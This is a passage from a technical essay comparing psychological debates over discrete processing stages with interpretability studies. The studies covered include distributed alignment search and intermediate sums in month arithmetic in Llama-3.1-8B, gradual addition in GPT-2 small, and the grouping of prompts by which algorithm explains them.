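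Jeff Miller looked for partial output more directly, by testing whether people begin to prepare a response when they have evaluated only part of a stimulus. According to Meyer and colleagues, his results show that they do in some circumstances but not in others. However, an early start does not show that the output is graded. Miller proposed a model in which evaluation sends a separate packet for each feature of the stimulus, and preparation begins when the first packet arrives. In the terms used for networks, this model violates the assumption of fixed order but not that of discrete values.

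Meyer and colleagues designed an experiment to test whether people prepare a response gradually or all at once. A word such as "TREE" signaled that a right arrow would follow, and a non-word such as "MAFE" signaled a left arrow. The subject saw this cue for 700 milliseconds, for around 200, or not at all, and then pressed the key that matched the arrow. If preparation is all-or-none, the reaction times after the 200-millisecond cue should be a mixture of fast times from fully prepared responses and slow times from unprepared ones. Gradual preparation could produce times that cluster in between. Both cases may have the same average, so the average alone can't distinguish them, and an IIA curve averaged over prompts has the same problem. The mixture prediction assumes only two states, but Meyer and colleagues count any finite set of levels as discrete, so a process with three separate levels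 could fail the test and still be discrete.

A middle position between a strict sequence and a continuous flow is that some processes run one after another and others run at the same time. *A Critical Path Generalization of the Additive Factor Method* (Schweickert, 1978) extended Sternberg's approach to tasks of this kind. Researchers could then infer part of the schedule, including some of the order, from reaction times. This is close to the partial order of a causal model, where two branches can proceed independently until a later step depends on both.

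The connectionists, who modelled thought with networks of simple units, questioned whether thought happens in ordered steps. *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, by McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton, is the opening chapter of their main collection, Rumelhart and McClelland's *Parallel distributed processing* (1986). It gives the example of a printed word in which every letter is smudged enough to be ambiguous. People can read the word, although each letter depends on the others for its identity, so they can't identify one letter first and build on it. The chapter also describes an experiment in which listeners heard a sound halfway between "to" and "the". They tended to hear "the" before "joke" and "to" before "drive", so a later word helped determine how they heard an earlier one. McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton also argued that each additional constraint takes a sequential machine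 more time, while people get faster when they have more constraints to use.

These examples are strong evidence against a simple chain in which each letter or word is finished before the next begins, but weaker evidence against stages in general. Sternberg points out that a later stage can return to earlier evidence, as when a reader revises the perception of a letter after seeing the letters around it. His stages are successive periods of processing, and the same machinery can work in more than one of them. The distinction between stages and machinery is easy to miss in a transformer because its layers run strictly one after another. Even so, the first addition may extend over many layers and overlap with the second.

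The connectionists McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton accept that over seconds and minutes thought moves through a sequence of states, changing perhaps two or three times a second, and they offer parallel processing as an account of what happens within each state. McClelland (1988), in *Connectionist Models and Psychological Evidence*, applies this to arithmetic, where each step in solving a problem would be a new state of the whole network. He cites a network by Rumelhart, Smolensky and others that plays tic-tac-toe by settling into one state per move, and adds that such states need not be as discrete as those in conventional models. He also grants that one could build an ordinary step-by-step computer out of connectionist units, so the choice of units doesn't determine whether a computation runs in discrete steps. When a transformer adds three numbers in one pass, the computation could be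 two successive states of this kind, or a single state that many partial results determine together.

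## Networks in which the assumed steps were found

Psychologists argued over stages for so long partly because they couldn't change a value partway through a person's thinking. Researchers can do this in a network, and in several networks the resulting answers closely match those of a step-by-step algorithm. Two early examples, both from 2023, are a tiny network that compares objects and an instruction-following model that checks prices. A study from May 2026 found an intermediate sum in a general-purpose language model, and also found that the addition step itself contained several computations running in parallel.

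### Comparing pairs of objects

Psychologists use the hierarchical equality task to test relational reasoning. It presents four objects in two pairs, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, while (A, B, C, C) is false. The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results:

$$L = (w = x), \qquad R = (y = z), \qquad \text{answer} = (L = R).$$

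Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network on this task for their 2023 paper on distributed alignment search (DAS). Each object was a random vector. The network got every test item right even though the test vectors were new to it, so it had not simply memorised particular objects.

Suppose the base input is (A, B, C, D) and the source input is (E, E, F, F). The correct answer for both is "true". If L, which records whether the left pair matches, is replaced in the base with its value from the source, the algorithm treats the left pair as matching and the right pair as not matching, so it predicts "false". In the first layer of a network with 16 units per layer, DAS found directions for which the algorithm's predictions were always right, an IIA of 1.00. The best score was 0.57 in the second layer and 0.50, which is chance, in the third. The comparisons are therefore available after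 the first layer but mostly not after the second. This fits the assumption that each step finishes at a definite point, although a network with three layers has little room to do anything gradually.

Two rival algorithms would solve the task equally well. One has L as its only intermediate variable and compares the right pair in the final step. It scored 0.90 in the same network and 0.99 in one with 32 units per layer, as expected of an algorithm that is part of the full one. The other passes on the identity of the first object and makes all the comparisons at the end. It never scored above 0.55. Geiger and colleagues also tried to split the directions for L into parts that held the separate objects. In BERT, a split of this kind scored 0.97 or more for a relation that turned out to be two separate words. In the small network it scored about 0.50, so that network had compared the objects.

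Without a learned rotation, the best alignment of the two comparisons with groups of individual neurons scored only 0.73.

An IIA of 1.00 doesn't prove that L has just two values. A layer of this kind can compute max(0, u) + max(0, −u) = |u|, where u is a weighted difference between two objects. This sum is a graded distance, which is zero for identical objects and can take many values for different ones. If the next layer treated every distance well above zero as "different", all the swaps would still give the right answer.

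### Checking a price against a range

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA language model further trained to follow instructions. They prompted Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between two amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then gave it a price. Alpaca was right 85% of the time.

Its layers have 4,096 dimensions, so it would be impractical to run DAS once for every possible number of dimensions k. The paper's new method, Boundless DAS, learns this number together with the rotation. The rotated coordinates form a row from 1 to 4,096, and each intermediate variable gets the stretch between two movable boundaries, $b_j$ and $b_{j+1}$. Coordinate i has the weight

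$$M_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i - b_j}{\beta}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_{j+1} - i}{\beta}\right),$$

where σ is the S-shaped sigmoid function. The weight is near 1 inside the stretch and near 0 outside. While β is large, a coordinate near a boundary takes part of its value from the source prompt and part from the base prompt, so gradient descent can move the boundary smoothly. β shrinks during training until every weight is practically 0 or 1. In successful runs each variable ended up with 5% to 10% of the dimensions.

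The researchers compared four algorithms, all of which would answer every prompt correctly:

| Intermediate variables | Best IIA | Approximate IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the price above the lower bound? | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Is it above the lower bound? Is it below the upper bound? | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The range itself, as one value | 0.72 | 0.60 |

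Take a base prompt with a range of 3 to 8 dollars and a price of 2, and a source prompt with a range of 1 to 5 and a price of 6. The answer to both is "no". If the experimenter copies only the lower-bound check from the source, the base price should pass both checks and the answer should become "yes". Swaps of this kind worked about as often as Alpaca got ordinary prompts right, and that is roughly the highest score one could expect. (IIA can go slightly above ordinary accuracy, because a swap sometimes corrects an error.)

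The clearest location was layer 10, a token or two after the price. The heatmaps suggest that the model later copies the results from there to the final token.

Because a rotation in this space has 16.8 million adjustable numbers, Wu and colleagues also checked whether the results carried over to new prompts. They trained a rotation for the lower-bound check on prompts with the range 5.49 to 8.49 dollars and tested it on prompts with the range 2.51 to 5.51. IIA was 0.94 on the original range and 0.95 on the new one. Directions that held only whether the price was above 5.49 would have failed, since a price of 4 dollars is below 5.49 but above the new lower bound. The two-check alignment still scored 0.83 both when the researchers put irrelevant text before the instruction and when they changed the required answers to "True" and "False". In a LLaMA model with random weights, Boundless DAS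 reached up to 69%, about the same as always giving the most common label, and this fell to zero in the transfer tests.

This is good evidence that Alpaca makes the comparisons and uses the results. It is much weaker evidence about when each comparison is finished, because the search covered only every fifth layer. A result that appears at layer 10 could have taken one layer to compute or five. The two comparisons also don't test whether steps happen in a fixed order, since neither depends on the other.

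### Counting months in Llama

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?". Other questions covered weekdays, 24-hour times, and plain addition with numbers from 1 to 100.

There was a plausible way to answer these questions in one step. Language models represent the months in a circle, and *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) had reported that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles for this kind of question. A model could start at August and go halfway round to February. The alternative has an intermediate sum:

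$$S = \text{number}(\text{month}) + \text{offset}, \qquad \text{answer} = \text{month}(S \bmod 12).$$

August becomes 8, the sum is 14, and taking away 12 leaves 2, which is February.

Llama's mistakes already hinted at the two-step algorithm. With offsets of up to 24 months, it was always right when the month number and the offset summed to 12 or less, but only 55% of the time when the sum was higher. If the model worked on a circle of months, "four months after November" should be no harder than "four months after January", but if it adds first, it has to subtract 12 only for the November question.

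Feucht and colleagues used DAS to look for three variables at the last token: the input month, the offset and the output month. For instance, swapping the input month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should give December. They trained DAS on 3,584 pairs of prompts and measured IIA on 512 others, using only prompts that Llama answered correctly. Separate swaps indicated that the offset reaches the last token at layer 15. The month arrives later, probably through an attention head in layer 18. The MLP in that layer then combines the month and the offset.

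| Task | Input, before the layer-18 MLP | Offset, before | Result, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

The paper's main text gives IIA above 95% for the inputs of the three cyclic tasks, but two of the figures in its appendix are slightly lower. The table uses the appendix figures. After the MLP, IIA for the input month falls by about 80 points, and the output month can now be swapped. The fall is evidence that the model has combined the inputs. If the last token still held August and "six" separately for later layers to combine, swapping the month alone would still work.

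The contrast between before and after the MLP is clear only for months, weekdays and hours. With plain addition, the result was as easy to swap as in the other tasks, but DAS could not cleanly separate the two numbers just before the MLP.

A location that held "February" would pass the same test for the output month as one that held 14. To distinguish them, the researchers took the layer-18 activity from "six months after August" and patched the relevant part of it into an addition prompt. If the model had gone directly to February, there would be no reason for it to answer 14. In over 60% of cases, it gave the full sum or the sum plus 100, such as 114. The patch never made it name a month. Questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but patching from them produced different numbers. The researchers suggest that the extra 100 appears because month calculations never require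 a hundreds digit, so the patch leaves that digit unsettled.

Patching also worked in the other direction, with activity from "6+8=" making Llama answer "February" to a question about months. At layer 18, the predicted answer appeared at least 40% of the time in all three cyclic tasks, compared with 4% to 14% by chance. For months, the rate was close to Llama's ordinary accuracy. These results also support the sole-route assumption, at least for months, because the patched sum largely determined the answer whatever month and offset the prompt contained.

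Llama's wrong answers are even better evidence of an intermediate sum. Llama fails on prompts such as "twenty months after October", but patching from these prompts into addition prompts produced the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63% of interventions. In these cases the model had added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month. If it had instead moved the wrong distance around a circle, there would have been no correct sum to patch. The experiment doesn't distinguish whether the model added wrongly or the patch failed in the other 37%.

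The match with the algorithm is looser for weekdays. The patches made sense only if Monday counted as 5, but a later experiment worked best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand the numbering. Because they chose the numbering after seeing the results, the weekday patches are a weaker test than the month patches.

The researchers also did not study how Llama turns the sum into a month. At the last token, the circular arrangement of months appears only in layers 22 to 25, well after the addition in layer 18. This is what we would expect if the steps happened in a fixed order, but the conversion could still begin from a partly computed sum.

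### Parallel sums inside one layer

The second half of the study examines the addition itself. Earlier work, including *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), had found that language models represent a number n as positions on several circles. For a circle with period T, the position is

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right),$$

which repeats every time n goes up by T. These are called Fourier features, after the method of building functions out of waves. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on addition prompts and found periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Applied to the other tasks, the same probes again showed circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, although months naturally repeat every 12.

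Each circle needs only the remainder after dividing by its period. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a shorter account from the interpretability company involved in the study, works through 6 + 8:

- for period 2, the remainders are 0 and 0, which add to 0
- for period 5, they are 1 and 3, which add to 4
- for period 10, they are 6 and 8, which add to 14 and leave 4

None of these sums depends on the result of another, whereas in written addition the tens digit depends on whether the units produced a carry. A remainder of 4 for period 10 fits 4, 14 and 24, and circles with larger periods can be used to distinguish these numbers. On the circle with period 20, for example, 14 is directly opposite both 4 and 24.

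The circles with large periods give the rough size of the number, and those with small periods separate it from its neighbours. Although the circle with period 100 has a different position for each number from 0 to 99, 13 and 14 are only 3.6 degrees apart on it. On the circle with period 2, they are 180 degrees apart.

To find the neurons responsible, the researchers measured how much of each layer-18 neuron's output went into the directions that DAS had found for the result. They chose a cut-off by eye and kept 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the MLP. Setting these to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, and on months, with offsets of up to 12, from 81% to 37%. Setting every other neuron in the MLP to zero instead left accuracy at 86% on addition and 78% on months. The 28 neurons therefore account for most of this layer's contribution to the task. The model can still get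 some answers without them, since 37% is far above the 8% expected from guessing a month.

The neurons form separate groups, one for each period. Each neuron multiplies two quantities, known as its gate and up activations. In 17 of the 28 neurons, one quantity depends mainly on the starting hour and the other mainly on the offset, at least when the task is about hours. One neuron has a gate that responds to hours divisible by 5 and an up activation that responds to offsets that leave a remainder of 1. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the multiplication helps the model combine the two inputs. The formula for adding angles gives a reason why it might:

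$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta.$$

The sum's position on the circle can be computed from products of the inputs' coordinates. Each neuron contributes only part of this result by adding a vector to the plane of its group's circle, and together the vectors point roughly to the correct remainder.

To test whether the circles affect the answer, the researchers set them to the positions for a different sum. For "four months after March", changing the sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. On average this worked for all four tasks, but only after they enlarged the circles to 10 times their natural size, and results varied a good deal between prompts. The change worked well for "seven months after January" and largely failed for "three months after January". Goodfire calls the account compelling but incomplete for this reason. The patches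 between tasks used activity at its natural strength, so the evidence that Llama computes a sum is stronger than the evidence that later layers use only these circles.

### Discrete days on a circle

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the same Llama model's values vary continuously around the weekday circle. They moved the activity at the weekday token around the circle in equal increments at layer 2 and measured the effect at layer 28. The later activity changed little near each day and quickly between days, so the response looked more like seven steps than a smooth turn. Moving halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of a time of day by less than 0.02 hours. Prompts expressing uncertainty between two days, such as "usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", mostly produced activity closer to the centre along one day's direction,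 and rarely in the gap between the days.

These results support discrete values for the weekday as an input. But weekdays are already discrete, and Gupta and colleagues note that part of the step pattern comes from the output scores for weekday names. Their experiments also don't cover the sum at layer 18. When Feucht and colleagues set just the two neurons of the period-2 group to zero at that layer, probability moved from the correct month to neighbouring months. So the later layers can respond to partial evidence for several sums, even if the intact model normally settles on one.

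### How general the mechanism is

Feucht and colleagues make no claim beyond Llama-3.1-8B, and a smaller model gave a different result. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) looked for the period-10 remainders in Llama-3.2-1B after training it on arithmetic. A linear probe at the answer position could read the remainders of the two inputs, but the remainder of their sum was almost absent. A failed probe is only weak evidence that a model doesn't compute something, but the difference is a reason not to assume that every Llama model adds the same way.

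*Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models on addition from scratch and found that the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, determined whether the circles emerged. When the answer took several tokens, the model had to compute remainders and formed circles. When the answer fit in one token, several strategies were possible, and the outcome depended on the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Research on other models has also described arithmetic as many heuristics combined.

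### The same computation at two levels of detail

At a coarse level of description, Llama answers the question about August in ordered steps. It adds the month's number to the offset, and later layers convert the sum into a month. At a finer level, the addition consists of smaller sums with different periods, which one MLP computes at the same time. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes this as an "interacting plurality" behind a single label.

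Both descriptions can be correct causal models of the same network. The finer model replaces S with a separate variable for each remainder. Each variable depends on the month and the offset, and none affects another. Grouping these variables gives back the two-step algorithm. Finding parallel sums is therefore not evidence against the order of the two steps, and successfully swapping the whole sum doesn't show that the addition is a single operation.

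The two models differ in which experiments they cover. Suppose a researcher takes the activity for a sum of 14 and replaces only the period-2 circle with the one for 7. The period-10 circle still indicates a number that ends in 4, but the period-2 circle now indicates an odd number. No whole number fits both, so the two-step algorithm does not predict the answer. Predicting it requires the finer model and an account of how later layers weigh conflicting circles.

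## Intermediate results that form gradually over several layers

In Llama-3.1-8B, a single MLP at layer 18 combines a month and an offset into their sum. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, found no such sudden change in GPT-2 small, a much smaller model trained to add three numbers. Between about layer 4 and layer 11, every algorithm with a real intermediate step predicted the results of some swaps correctly and others wrongly. This may be evidence against definite completion, the assumption that an intermediate variable is absent before some layer and complete after it, but that depends on what happens on individual prompts, which an average score doesn't show.

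### Seven algorithms for one sum

GPT-2 small has 12 layers and represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers. Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned it on prompts such as "4+2+8=", where each number is between 1 and 10, until it solved the task perfectly. Only 1,000 such prompts exist, and the fine-tuning used 2,560 examples, so the network probably saw most of the prompts and could have memorised some answers.

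Seven causal models describe ways to compute X + Y + Z. Each has one intermediate variable P, which holds X, Y, Z, X + Y, Y + Z, X + Z or the full sum. The model then adds whatever P leaves out, so if P is Y + Z, the answer is X + P. If swaps at a layer work for X, Y and Z separately, the layer has not added anything yet. If they work for X + Y but not for X or Y alone, the layer has already added X and Y.

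For each of the seven, the researchers ran distributed alignment search (DAS) at all 12 layers, with subspaces of 64, 128 and 256 dimensions. They searched all six token positions together, a total of 4,608 numbers per layer, and trained each alignment on 256,000 pairs of prompts. The results were stable across the three sizes, and the published curves are for 256 dimensions.

Suppose the network worked in discrete steps, adding X and Y in layer 6 and then Z in layer 9, on every prompt. With a perfect alignment, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) would look like this:

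| What P holds | Layers 1–5 | Layers 6–8 | Layers 9–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X alone, or Y alone | 1 | near 0.1 | near 0.1 |
| Z alone | 1 | 1 | near 0.1 |
| X + Y | 1 | 1 | near 0.1 |
| Y + Z, or X + Z | 1 | near 0.1 | near 0.1 |
| X + Y + Z | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The sums score 1 even before the network has added anything, because a swap gives the same result whether a layer holds the separate numbers or their sum. Drops in the scores are therefore the better sign of where each addition happens. The score for X should drop sharply in the layer that does the first addition, and the score for X + Y in the layer that does the second.

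The measured curves agree with this table at both ends. X, Y and Z could each be swapped accurately up through layer 4, and at layer 11 only the full sum could. In between, the scores changed gradually over several layers, and all three pairwise sums were partly right. X + Y did better than the other two pairs, and Z did better than X or Y, as expected if the network adds X and Y first. Pîslar and colleagues suggest that this order comes from the attention mechanism, since the network can attend to X when it processes Y but can't attend to Z, which comes later.

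The partial scores for Y + Z and X + Z don't show that the network ever computes those sums. If all three numbers are still separate on some prompts, swapping any two of them will work on those prompts.

The algorithm in which P is the full sum scored perfectly at every layer, including the early ones where the network had added nothing. The algorithm predicts that a swap will produce the source prompt's answer, and this must happen when the swap replaces everything the answer depends on. It would score just as well on a network that had memorised all 1,000 answers. Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model, because it has no internal step that could be wrong. Its perfect score shows that 256 of the 4,608 dimensions can carry everything about the prompt that affects the answer, but it doesn't show how the network computes the answer.

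### What an IIA of 70% means

If 70% of swaps succeed, the algorithm could be mostly right, or it could be what Pîslar and colleagues call "a completely misleading explanation". The pattern of failures over pairs of prompts can at least partly distinguish these cases, which the average success rate doesn't.

The model may have finished the first addition by this layer on some prompts but not others. If a swap works only when the addition is finished on both prompts, and it is finished on 84% of prompts, the expected IIA is 0.84 × 0.84, or about 0.71. Swaps would then succeed for each finished prompt with 84% of its partners, and for each unfinished prompt with none. If only the source prompt had to be finished, a share of 70% would give about the same IIA.

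Another possibility is that the network has only partly completed the addition on every prompt. For example, suppose the activity DAS has found carries 92% of the difference between two sums, the other 8% is still somewhere else, and the network rounds to the nearest whole number. A swap from 2+3 to 5+1 should raise P by 1. The actual increase is 0.92, which rounds to the right answer. A swap from 1+1 to 10+10 should raise P by 18 but raises it by only 16.56, so the answer is off by one. Swaps succeed whenever the two sums differ by 6 or less, which happens in 73% of cases for numbers from 1 to 10.

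Swaps could also just fail at random, with no connection to the prompts. These three cases have nearly the same IIA but look different in other ways:

| Illustrative case | IIA | Success rate of a single prompt | Largest group in which every swap works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% of prompts have finished, 16% have not | 0.71 | 84% or 0% | 84% of prompts |
| All prompts are 92% of the way | 0.73 | from 28% (for 1+1) to 88% (for sums of 11) | 58% of prompts |
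| 30% of swaps fail at random | 0.70 | about 70% for all | about 9 out of 100 prompts |

The 58% in the middle row are the prompts where X + Y is between 8 and 14, since no two of those sums are more than 6 apart. The algorithm can therefore work perfectly on a large group of prompts that have not finished the step, and in this example those prompts are no further along than the rest. To tell whether some prompts have finished or all are partway, one has to look at which swaps fail and how. If some have finished and others have not, the distance between two sums shouldn't matter, and a finished 1+1 should exchange perfectly with a finished 10+10. If all are partway, failures should become more common with distance, and the wrong answers should fall just short of the predicted ones.

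Pîslar and colleagues conclude from their curves that each layer represents different quantities for different inputs. The curves are compatible with that, and the computation for each prompt could then still finish in a single jump, at a layer that varies between prompts. But the curves are averages over pairs, and they would look much the same if the computation for every prompt passed slowly through the same half-finished states. Only this second case contradicts the assumption that a step is completed at a definite point. An incomplete alignment could also lower the scores.

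The theory doesn't require researchers to rely on the average. According to Pîslar and colleagues, IIA is one instance of the broader notion of approximate abstraction in Geiger and colleagues' theory. To define a score, researchers choose how to measure the similarity of two results, which interventions to include, and how to aggregate across them. A score computed separately for each pair from the probabilities of all 28 possible sums would be much better than IIA at detecting a partly finished step.

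Experiments on other tasks give some evidence that models finish forming an intermediate result at an earlier layer on some prompts than on others. To complete "the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands is", a model might first find France, which researchers call the bridge entity, and then its capital. For *Hopping Too Late* (2024), researchers copied the activity at one position into a separate prompt and let the model continue the text. They counted the bridge entity as present at a layer if it appeared in any of three sampled continuations. They found it in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and setting, and the first layer at which they found it differed between prompts. But a value that grows slowly also becomes readable at some first layer, so the experiment doesn't show that the value jumps on any single prompt.

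*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) uses the logit lens to follow the bridge entity through a trained model. Evidence for the entity accumulates over the layers and is strong by layer 5, which the paper describes as a transition between the two hops. Differences in timing between prompts could also explain this gradual rise.

*Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) compares interventions aimed at the input value with interventions aimed at the output value in calculations with months, weekdays and clock times. The input interventions have larger effects in early layers, and the output interventions have larger effects in late ones. The paper places the change from one to the other at the intermediate layer where the two effects are closest in size, and finds it at a consistent depth across the three tasks. A second method of locating the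 crossing gave estimates for the tasks that agreed to within 2.5% of the model's depth. This is good evidence about where the change happens, but not about how sudden it is, because the two effects would cross at some layer whether they changed quickly or slowly.

### Combining several algorithms

Pîslar and colleagues' solution is to stop looking for one algorithm that covers all prompts. Their combined causal model assigns each prompt to one of several algorithms and activates only the intermediate variable of that algorithm. The others get an empty value. Their example divides the prompts by the size of X:

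$$
\text{answer} = \begin{cases} P_{XY} + Z & \text{if } X \le 3\\ X + P_{YZ} & \text{if } 3 < X \le 6\\ P_{XYZ} & \text{if } X > 6 \end{cases}
$$

Here the network would add X and Y first when X is small, add Y and Z first when X is medium-sized, and use no intermediate step that the model describes when X is large. This division is only an illustration. In the experiments, an algorithm finds the groups from the results of the swaps:

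1. Take one layer and one of the candidate algorithms, with the alignment that DAS has already learned for it. Run the swap for every pair of prompts in both directions.
2. Draw a graph with one node per prompt, 1,000 in all. Give the edge between two prompts a weight of 1 if the swap works in both directions, 0.5 if it works in only one, and 0 if it fails in both. The average weight over all pairs is the IIA of that algorithm.
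3. Repeat this for the other candidates, and choose a threshold for IIA, such as 0.95.
4. In each graph, sort the prompts by how well they are connected. Add them to a group in that order, as long as the average weight within the group stays at or above the threshold.
5. Keep the largest group that any candidate has produced, assign it to that candidate, and remove its prompts from all the graphs.
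6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with the remaining prompts. Assign whatever is left at the end to the trivial model.

The paper's worked example has eight prompts, made of ones and twos, and two candidate algorithms. The better algorithm has an IIA of 8/28, or about 0.29, over all eight prompts. With a threshold of 0.4, the procedure finds five prompts on which that algorithm's IIA is 0.45. The other three have no connections to each other in the second graph, so the procedure assigns them to the trivial model. The combined model explains five of the eight prompts, or 62%.

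That percentage is what Pîslar and colleagues call the strength of a hypothesis, the share of inputs that the trivial model does not handle:

$$\text{strength} = 1 - \frac{\text{inputs assigned to the trivial model}}{\text{all inputs}}.$$

Faithfulness is the IIA within the groups. Assigning every prompt to the trivial model always gives perfect faithfulness but zero strength. If every prompt is assigned to the two-step algorithm instead, the strength is 1 and the faithfulness is that algorithm's IIA. Between these extremes, a stricter threshold leaves fewer prompts explained.

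Geiger and colleagues used a stricter version of this idea in 2021. They looked for the largest subset of 1,000 examples on which an algorithm held without exception, so a single failed swap kept two examples out of the same subset. They also required swaps that change the output. The newer method tolerates some failures and allows several algorithms at once, but it doesn't require swaps to change the output.

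For the addition task, Pîslar and colleagues applied the method to layer 7, in the middle of the gradual transition, with thresholds of 1, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8. At thresholds of 0.9 and above, combinations such as Z with Y + Z, or Z with X + Z, explained more prompts than any of their members did alone, and the combination of all the candidates did best. At 0.8, combinations no longer had this advantage.

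Some of this follows from the procedure, which starts with the largest group that any single candidate can achieve, so a combination can't be weaker than its best member. Only the size of the improvement is informative, and interpreting it requires knowing how large a group could arise by chance.

### Figures from the Boolean task

The second task has few enough inputs to work this out. GPT-2 small, fine-tuned again, reads an expression of the form

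$$OP_1\big(OP_2(X)\ B\ OP_3(Y)\big),$$

where X and Y are true or false, B is "and" or "or", and each OP either negates its input or leaves it alone. There are 64 possible inputs, and the network gets all of them right.

A person could evaluate the expression from the inside out by computing X′ = OP₂(X) and Y′ = OP₃(Y), combining the two with B, and applying OP₁ last. They could also use De Morgan's laws to apply OP₁ before B. "Not (X′ and Y′)" is the same as "(not X′) or (not Y′)", so they could compute V = OP₁(X′) and W = OP₁(Y′), change "and" to "or" if OP₁ is a negation, and then combine V and W. Pîslar and colleagues built a separate causal model for each variable in these two procedures. They analysed layer 10, where the scores of the different models began to separate and X had a lower IIA than X′.

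At full faithfulness, no single algorithm explained more than 50% of the inputs, while a combination with X′ explained 75%. For OP₂ and V, each algorithm alone explained less than 50%, and the combination explained 88%. At a threshold of 0.8, every algorithm explained all the inputs, whether alone or combined.

Swapping a part of the network that has no effect on the answer would give a baseline for these numbers. Such a swap never changes the answer, and the algorithm for X also predicts no change when both prompts have the same value of X. X is true in 32 of the 64 inputs, and every swap among those 32 would count as a success, so an irrelevant location would explain 50% of the inputs at full faithfulness. Of the remaining 32 inputs, 16 have the same value of X′. The algorithm for X′ would handle those equally well, bringing the total to 48 inputs, or 75%.

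The paper gives these same figures for single algorithms and for the combination with X′, so the two figures are no evidence that the layer-10 alignments had an effect, though they don't rule one out. The 88% is better evidence, because it amounts to 56 inputs, while an irrelevant location would reach at most 48 with OP₂ and V.

The 0.8 threshold has a similar weakness. A swap that did nothing would agree with the algorithm for X in about 75% of cases, because two random inputs have different values of X only half the time, and when they do, the difference changes the answer only half the time. The same holds for X′, OP₂ and V. The problem is much smaller in the addition task, where an irrelevant location would explain only the 10% of prompts that have the same X, or the same X + Y.

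Strength also makes a combination look broader than it is, because the method scores swaps only between prompts in the same group. If one algorithm covers 50% of the inputs and another covers 25%, the tested swaps make up 31% of all pairs (0.5² + 0.25²). For a single algorithm that held on 75% of the inputs, they would make up 56%. The combined model has no clear prediction for a swap from one group to the other, since the variable used for the base prompt is empty in the source prompt.

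### Testing the groups on new inputs

The procedure assigns each prompt to a group whose algorithm already works on it, then measures how well the algorithms work on their groups. If the resulting list of prompts reflects something about the network, there should be a rule that predicts which group a new prompt belongs to. In the addition task, the procedure used all 1,000 prompts to form the groups, so none were left to test such a rule.

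Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) added this test in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, a follow-up that Geiger also co-wrote. They connect two inputs only if the swap works in both directions, search for groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected, and then train a classifier to predict which group an unseen input belongs to. They include only inputs that the network answers correctly, so an ordinary mistake can't count as a failure of the algorithm.

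One experiment by Li and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a language model from Google. The prompt describes ten people, each in a phrase such as "John fills a cup with beer", and then asks who filled a particular container. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer through one intermediate variable, the position of the right phrase in the list. Swaps at layer 15 connected only 24% of the pairs. The hypothesis worked when the question was about the first three phrases or the last one, and mostly failed for the six in between. Li and colleagues note that Gur-Arieh and colleagues had already found this pattern by hand.

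The grouping carried over to new prompts. A classifier that used only the phrase's position selected prompts with 90% IIA. Another selected prompts with 98% IIA using features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the model's activity as a small number of active features out of many. The first and last phrases name different people, so these swaps should usually change the answer, and a location with no effect would have failed the test. This is good evidence that the model uses position at the edges of the list. The grouping doesn't explain what the model does in the middle, but it does identify the prompts that still need explaining.

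Their second experiment shows how misleading a partial score can be. They trained GPT-2 small to evaluate (o₁ and o₂) or o₃, where each of the three conditions is true half the time, and looked for the final answer inside the network. At one position in layer 7, before the last token, they found it with an IIA of about 0.78. One might take this for an answer that is roughly three quarters finished. However, one group consisted mostly of inputs in which "o₁ and o₂" is false. On those inputs the answer is simply o₃, so a location that holds o₃ and nothing else passes every test for the answer. A short calculation confirms that this is a plausible explanation:

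- When o₃ is true in the source prompt, which happens half the time, the swap makes the answer true and the algorithm agrees.
- When o₃ is false, the result depends on "o₁ and o₂" in the base prompt but the prediction depends on it in the source prompt. The two agree 62.5% of the time.

The expected IIA is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625, or 0.81, close to the measured 0.78. The location held a complete value of a different variable.

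Li and colleagues then repeated the procedure one step further down. They found "o₁ and o₂" with an almost perfect score at a later position in layer 7 and a partial score at an earlier position in layer 5. The grouping showed that this second partial score came from o₁ alone. In both cases, the partial score came from a finished part of the result rather than a half-formed whole. They conclude that the network computes (o₁ and o₂) or o₃ as written, not the equivalent (o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃).

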